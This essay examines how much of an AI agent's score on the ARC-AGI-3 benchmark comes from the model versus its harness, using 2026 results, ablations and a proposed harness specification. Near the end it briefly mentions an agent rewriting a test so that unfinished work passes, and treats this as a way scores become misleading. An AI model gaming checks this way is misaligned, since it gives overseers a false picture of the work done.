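IBM and the quiz's producers agreed that Watson's contest would leave out categories in which the host explains a new kind of puzzle before play begins. For example, the host might say that each clue is a word made of two postal abbreviations, and that contestants have to name the states. The clue "Vain" stands for Virginia and Indiana. IBM's engineers would have had to prepare Watson for such puzzles, whereas a language model of 2026 can use the host's explanation as its instructions, without searching for anything.

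## How much of a hybrid's success belongs to the model?

Researchers can test a language model without its search engine, but not without a harness, because some software has to show the model its input and carry out its commands. They can only swap one harness for another. In 2026, such swaps changed scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 by tens of points, with no change to the model. We therefore can't assign a single percentage of a score to the model, but a harness that only lets a model remember its own conclusions deserves much less credit than one that contains a person's strategy for the game.

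ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set of games, which it sends to AI companies' servers but doesn't publish. Outside developers mostly use the 25 public games. Scores on the two sets aren't interchangeable. In its testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them under the standard conditions, with 13.3% compared to 7.8% on the semi-private games.

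| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public), with two settings changed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private) | 99.9% (semi-private), with an adapter for OpenAI's models |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% (semi-private) | 100% (public), with NVIDIA's AVO |

### What the harnesses did

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost its record of past moves and notes.

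OpenAI's own harness kept the private reasoning. When the history grew too long, it replaced the old part with a summary, a technique called compaction. Sol's score nearly tripled, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

For Astra, ARC Prize ran an adapter that did the same two things. The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings, max and high. ARC Prize reports that at max, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The scores were 54.8% and 99.9% at high, and 38.6% and 98.4% at medium. More reasoning therefore helped Astra a lot with the standard harness but made little difference with the adapter. At the high setting, the adapter run also cost less, $18,817 instead of $40,705.

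Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". That setting should leave very little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably came from something else, such as summarising old moves instead of dropping them.

Claude Opus 4.6 used a different kind of harness. In tests with Duke University, the model scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness but 0% on an unfamiliar one, as The Decoder reports. Opus 4.6 could therefore read the grid and send commands well enough to play, but the strategies people had built into the harness did not help with the unfamiliar game. The general approach has done better. Faisal reports that a similar harness, in which a small open model writes and runs Python code during the game, won the first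 milestone prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition.

NVIDIA got its 100% by connecting Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up code for graphics chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory of earlier results and conclusions, and a supervisor program steers the agent towards a new approach if it gets stuck. The combined system finished all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions.

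NVIDIA warns that the difference from 30% doesn't measure AVO's contribution. The game sets and reasoning settings both differed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers only the high reasoning setting for these games, because testing time was short. NVIDIA also took parts of its game interface from VISTA, a harness that other researchers had built for ARC-AGI-3. VISTA had already completed the same 183 levels with Opus 5, in 7,542 actions. Strands Agents reported 99.95% with Opus 5 and a third harness.

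Three different harnesses brought Opus 5 to a perfect or nearly perfect score, so no trick unique to one of them can have been essential. The model could evidently work out the games once it had decent support. But the public games have been available since March, which makes these results weaker evidence than Astra's about unfamiliar games.

### Memory, knowledge and procedure

When a model scores higher because it can keep its own earlier work, more of the gain belongs to the model than when people give it solutions, even if both raise the score by 40 points. Everything OpenAI's two settings preserved came from the model's own play. The hand-made harness for Opus 4.6 was closer to giving the model solutions.

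Chollet applies a similar rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He accepts general settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. This rule allows OpenAI's settings but excludes the hand-made harness. AVO is a mixed case because it puts a general agent behind an interface made for the test.

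Applying the rule requires reading the harness itself, because developers may describe their own work generously. In the forum thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv relayed a claim from one harness's developers that the harness wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was entirely specific, as anyone could see from its prompts.

Some harnesses supply a good way of working, rather than memory or facts about the games. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested one general agent with the same code and prompts on ARC-AGI-3's public games, a set of text-based mazes, and the practical command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. The agent used Codex, OpenAI's coding software, so the model could write programs and keep files.

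With Sol at its max setting, this general agent scored 89.6% on the public games. The same model scored 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. The comparison isn't exact, because Rodionov's agent also received pictures of the screen and a description of the controls and the goal. Still, the result is good evidence that Sol's low official score came more from missing tools and memory than from an inability to understand the games.

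A version made for ARC-AGI-3 scored higher still, at 97.9%. It sorted the agent's records by level and attempt, made the model keep a written account of how the game worked, and used a script to restart the game after each loss. The general agent could have done all of this itself, and Rodionov gave the ARC-AGI-3 version no extra rules or solutions.

The restarts are the clearest example. The general agent's model already had instructions on when to restart but didn't always use them well. Having a script handle restarts instead closed about 34–60% of the gap between a version of the general agent and the specialised one. Chollet's rule would exclude the script because Rodionov wrote it for this benchmark, although it contains much less human insight than a strategy for winning.

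Rodionov also changed one instruction in the general agent, telling the model to stop and report whenever it was unsure instead of continuing until it finished. No person answered these reports. A program reminded the model of its goal and told it to carry on. This change raised the average score on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 points and helped in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes, but made little consistent difference on Terminal-Bench. The agent also used more computation on both kinds of game, which may explain the improvement.

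### The dispute over test conditions

OpenAI argued that a benchmark never measures a model alone, because the score also depends on the settings, the harness and the prompt. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning between steps, and ChatGPT and Codex also keep it. The standard harness didn't keep that reasoning, so it tested Sol under conditions most of its users would never meet.

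ARC Prize wanted to measure the general intelligence of the model, not the skill of the people building systems around it. Its policy is to test every human and machine by the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. The Opus 4.6 result shows that if developers could submit any harness, a high score might mean only that somebody had studied the games carefully.

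But the same procedure can suit some models better than others. According to The Decoder, the main dispute was whether ARC Prize had run Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. Chollet said ARC Prize had discussed compaction with OpenAI at length, and he welcomed the company's progress on the problem. He conceded using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and costs clearly.

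OpenAI had the better argument about Sol, because human players keep their reasoning between moves. But ARC Prize was also right to keep a common standard. It now publishes results from both harnesses under separate labels and explains that they measure different things. The standard harness tests a model with the same minimal setup as every other model, while the adapter tests it with the memory its developer designed for it.

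Neither harness isolates the model completely, partly because developers train models with particular harnesses. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an experiment called Polar, in which further training improved one model by 0.6 points with its own developer's harness and by 22.6 points with Codex. Developers can also train a model for a type of puzzle, and reading the harness would not reveal that training.

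### Taking one gap apart

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested which features of the adapter mattered, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games where the adapter was already known to help. The standard harness invites the model to save notes for later, and the adapter doesn't, so Lencevicius treated this invitation as a separate component.

| Version | Average score | Change from the version above |
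|---|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites notes | 9.2 | |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 63.1 | +53.8 |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 36.3 | −26.8 |
| Adapter: summarises, keeps private reasoning, no invitation | 71.8 | +35.5 |

The three changes account for 86%, −43% and 57% of the total gap of 62.6 points. These shares add up to 100% only because removing the invitation counts as a loss. Private reasoning might have contributed less if the model had still been taking notes, since notes and private reasoning can preserve the same conclusions, but Lencevicius didn't test that combination.

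These numbers are also very uncertain, because each version's score for a game comes from one run. In one game, two runs of the same version scored 71.4 and 18.1. Counting the higher run instead of the lower would cut the share attributed to private reasoning from 57% to 35%.

Lencevicius has firmer evidence about when memory matters. In a separate test, OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna had to recall a fact from earlier in a task and choose from ten answers. With the full history, it was right in all 200 cases. When the harness had dropped the relevant part, it was still right in all 200 if it could look the fact up again. If it couldn't, it was right in only 15, compared with about 20 expected from guessing.

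Losing a conclusion that took 50 moves to reach is much worse than losing a web address that the model can search for again. In ARC-AGI-3, a model may be able to rediscover a forgotten rule, but the extra moves lower its score.

### Why the shares need not add up

To separate the contributions of a model and a harness, we have to change each one while keeping the other the same. Here is an invented example with two models and two harnesses:

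| | Plain harness | Harness with memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker model** | 10% | 20% |
| **Stronger model** | 30% | 90% |

Going from the worst combination to the best adds 80 points. If we change the model first, it adds 20 points and the harness then adds 60. If we change the harness first, it adds 10 and the model then adds 70. The model's share of the improvement is therefore either 25% or 87.5%, depending only on which we change first.

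The better model alone adds 20 points and the better harness alone adds 10, which makes 30. The other 50 points come from the interaction, the extra gain from having both:

90 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 50

This could happen if the stronger model was the only one that worked out anything worth remembering. Averaging the two orders would give the model 45 points and the harness 35, but this is just a convenient way to divide the credit. It doesn't mean that either part would produce that gain by itself.

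The interaction between model and agent can also be tiny. At the same "xhigh" reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% with Rodionov's general agent and 71.1% with the specialised one, while Sol scored 70.8% and 92.2%. The specialised agent added about 21 points with either model, and the better model added 20 to 21 points with either agent, so it is reasonable to give each about half the credit for the combined gain.

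At the max setting, the specialised agent added only 8.3 points to Sol's score. This doesn't prove that stronger models need less help, because Sol already had 89.6% and little left to gain. Researchers need harder tasks to tell whether a harness no longer makes a difference or the scores are too close to the maximum to show one.

Larger studies use the same method with more models and harnesses. *When Agents Fail* (2026) crosses up to four models with four harnesses and repeats every task four times. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction, and differences between repeated runs. Measuring the differences between runs is important because luck can otherwise look like an effect of the harness, as it may have in Lencevicius's single runs.

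Harnesses also matter outside games, in ordinary work. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a comparison on programming tasks, Claw-SWE-Bench, in which the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. Evidence is mixed on whether the harness changes how models rank. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 combinations in which the ranking of models reversed between harnesses, while *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites another in which scores shifted but the ranking stayed stable. Models with similar scores can easily swap places, so a narrow lead in one harness is weak evidence that a model is better.

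Another useful check is to replace the language model with a much simpler program. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) does this on an early preview of the games. The program kept a map of every screen it had seen and headed for the nearest move it hadn't tried. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it solved 10 levels of the three private games. An agent based on GPT-4.1 solved 5, and random moves solved 6.

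If a harness contained a search like this one, its language model might deserve very little credit. This is less of a worry under the final scoring of ARC-AGI-3, which heavily penalises programs that try almost everything.

### Recording the harness and the human work

Nobody can repeat these comparisons without knowing exactly what each harness contained. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, propose describing every harness in terms of eight components:

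- **Planning:** how the agent divides up a task and decides when to stop.
- **Context and memory:** what the model sees and what the system keeps.
- **Tools:** which actions are available and how the model requests them.
- **Operational knowledge:** lasting instructions and procedures.
- **Sandboxing:** which files, networks and programs the agent can reach.
- **Permissions:** which actions need a person's approval.
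- **Checking and logging:** how the system tests its work and records what happened.
- **Running the task:** time limits, retries and saved progress.

This list would have made the dispute about Sol easier to follow, since the two harnesses differed mainly in the second component. It would also help expose a hand-made strategy, which would usually be listed under planning or operational knowledge. Gertler and colleagues developed the list from coding agents and say its usefulness for other kinds of agent still needs testing.

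They also want reports to state the model version, the budget and any changes the agent makes to its own harness during a run. In one case they cite, a single agent produced a broken computer game in 20 minutes for $9, while a fuller harness with the same model produced a working one in six hours for $200. Some of that improvement may have come from the extra time and money.

The changes an agent makes during a run can also make its score misleading. An agent that rewrites a test to accept unfinished work may score higher for doing less. But if a model writes itself a useful tool during the task, we should count the tool as part of the model's achievement, because no person prepared it.

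The number of test tasks matters too. Gertler and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on SWE-Bench Mobile with one coding harness and 12% with another. That is a sixfold difference, but with 50 tasks it means the model solved one task with the first harness and six with the second.

To judge generality, testers should also finalize the harness before anyone sees the test tasks, then record how many hours people spend adapting it to each new kind of task. Suppose two systems score 80% on ten new kinds of task, but engineers spent five minutes connecting the first system to each task and two weeks rewriting the second. Most of the second system's flexibility then came from the engineers.

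Rodionov's general agent comes close to the first system because its code and prompts stayed the same for games, mazes and command-line work, though someone still had to write a description and an interface for each. NVIDIA likewise kept the core of AVO and changed only the tools and evaluation for the new task. We could judge AVO's generality better from a record of the hours those changes took than from its perfect score.
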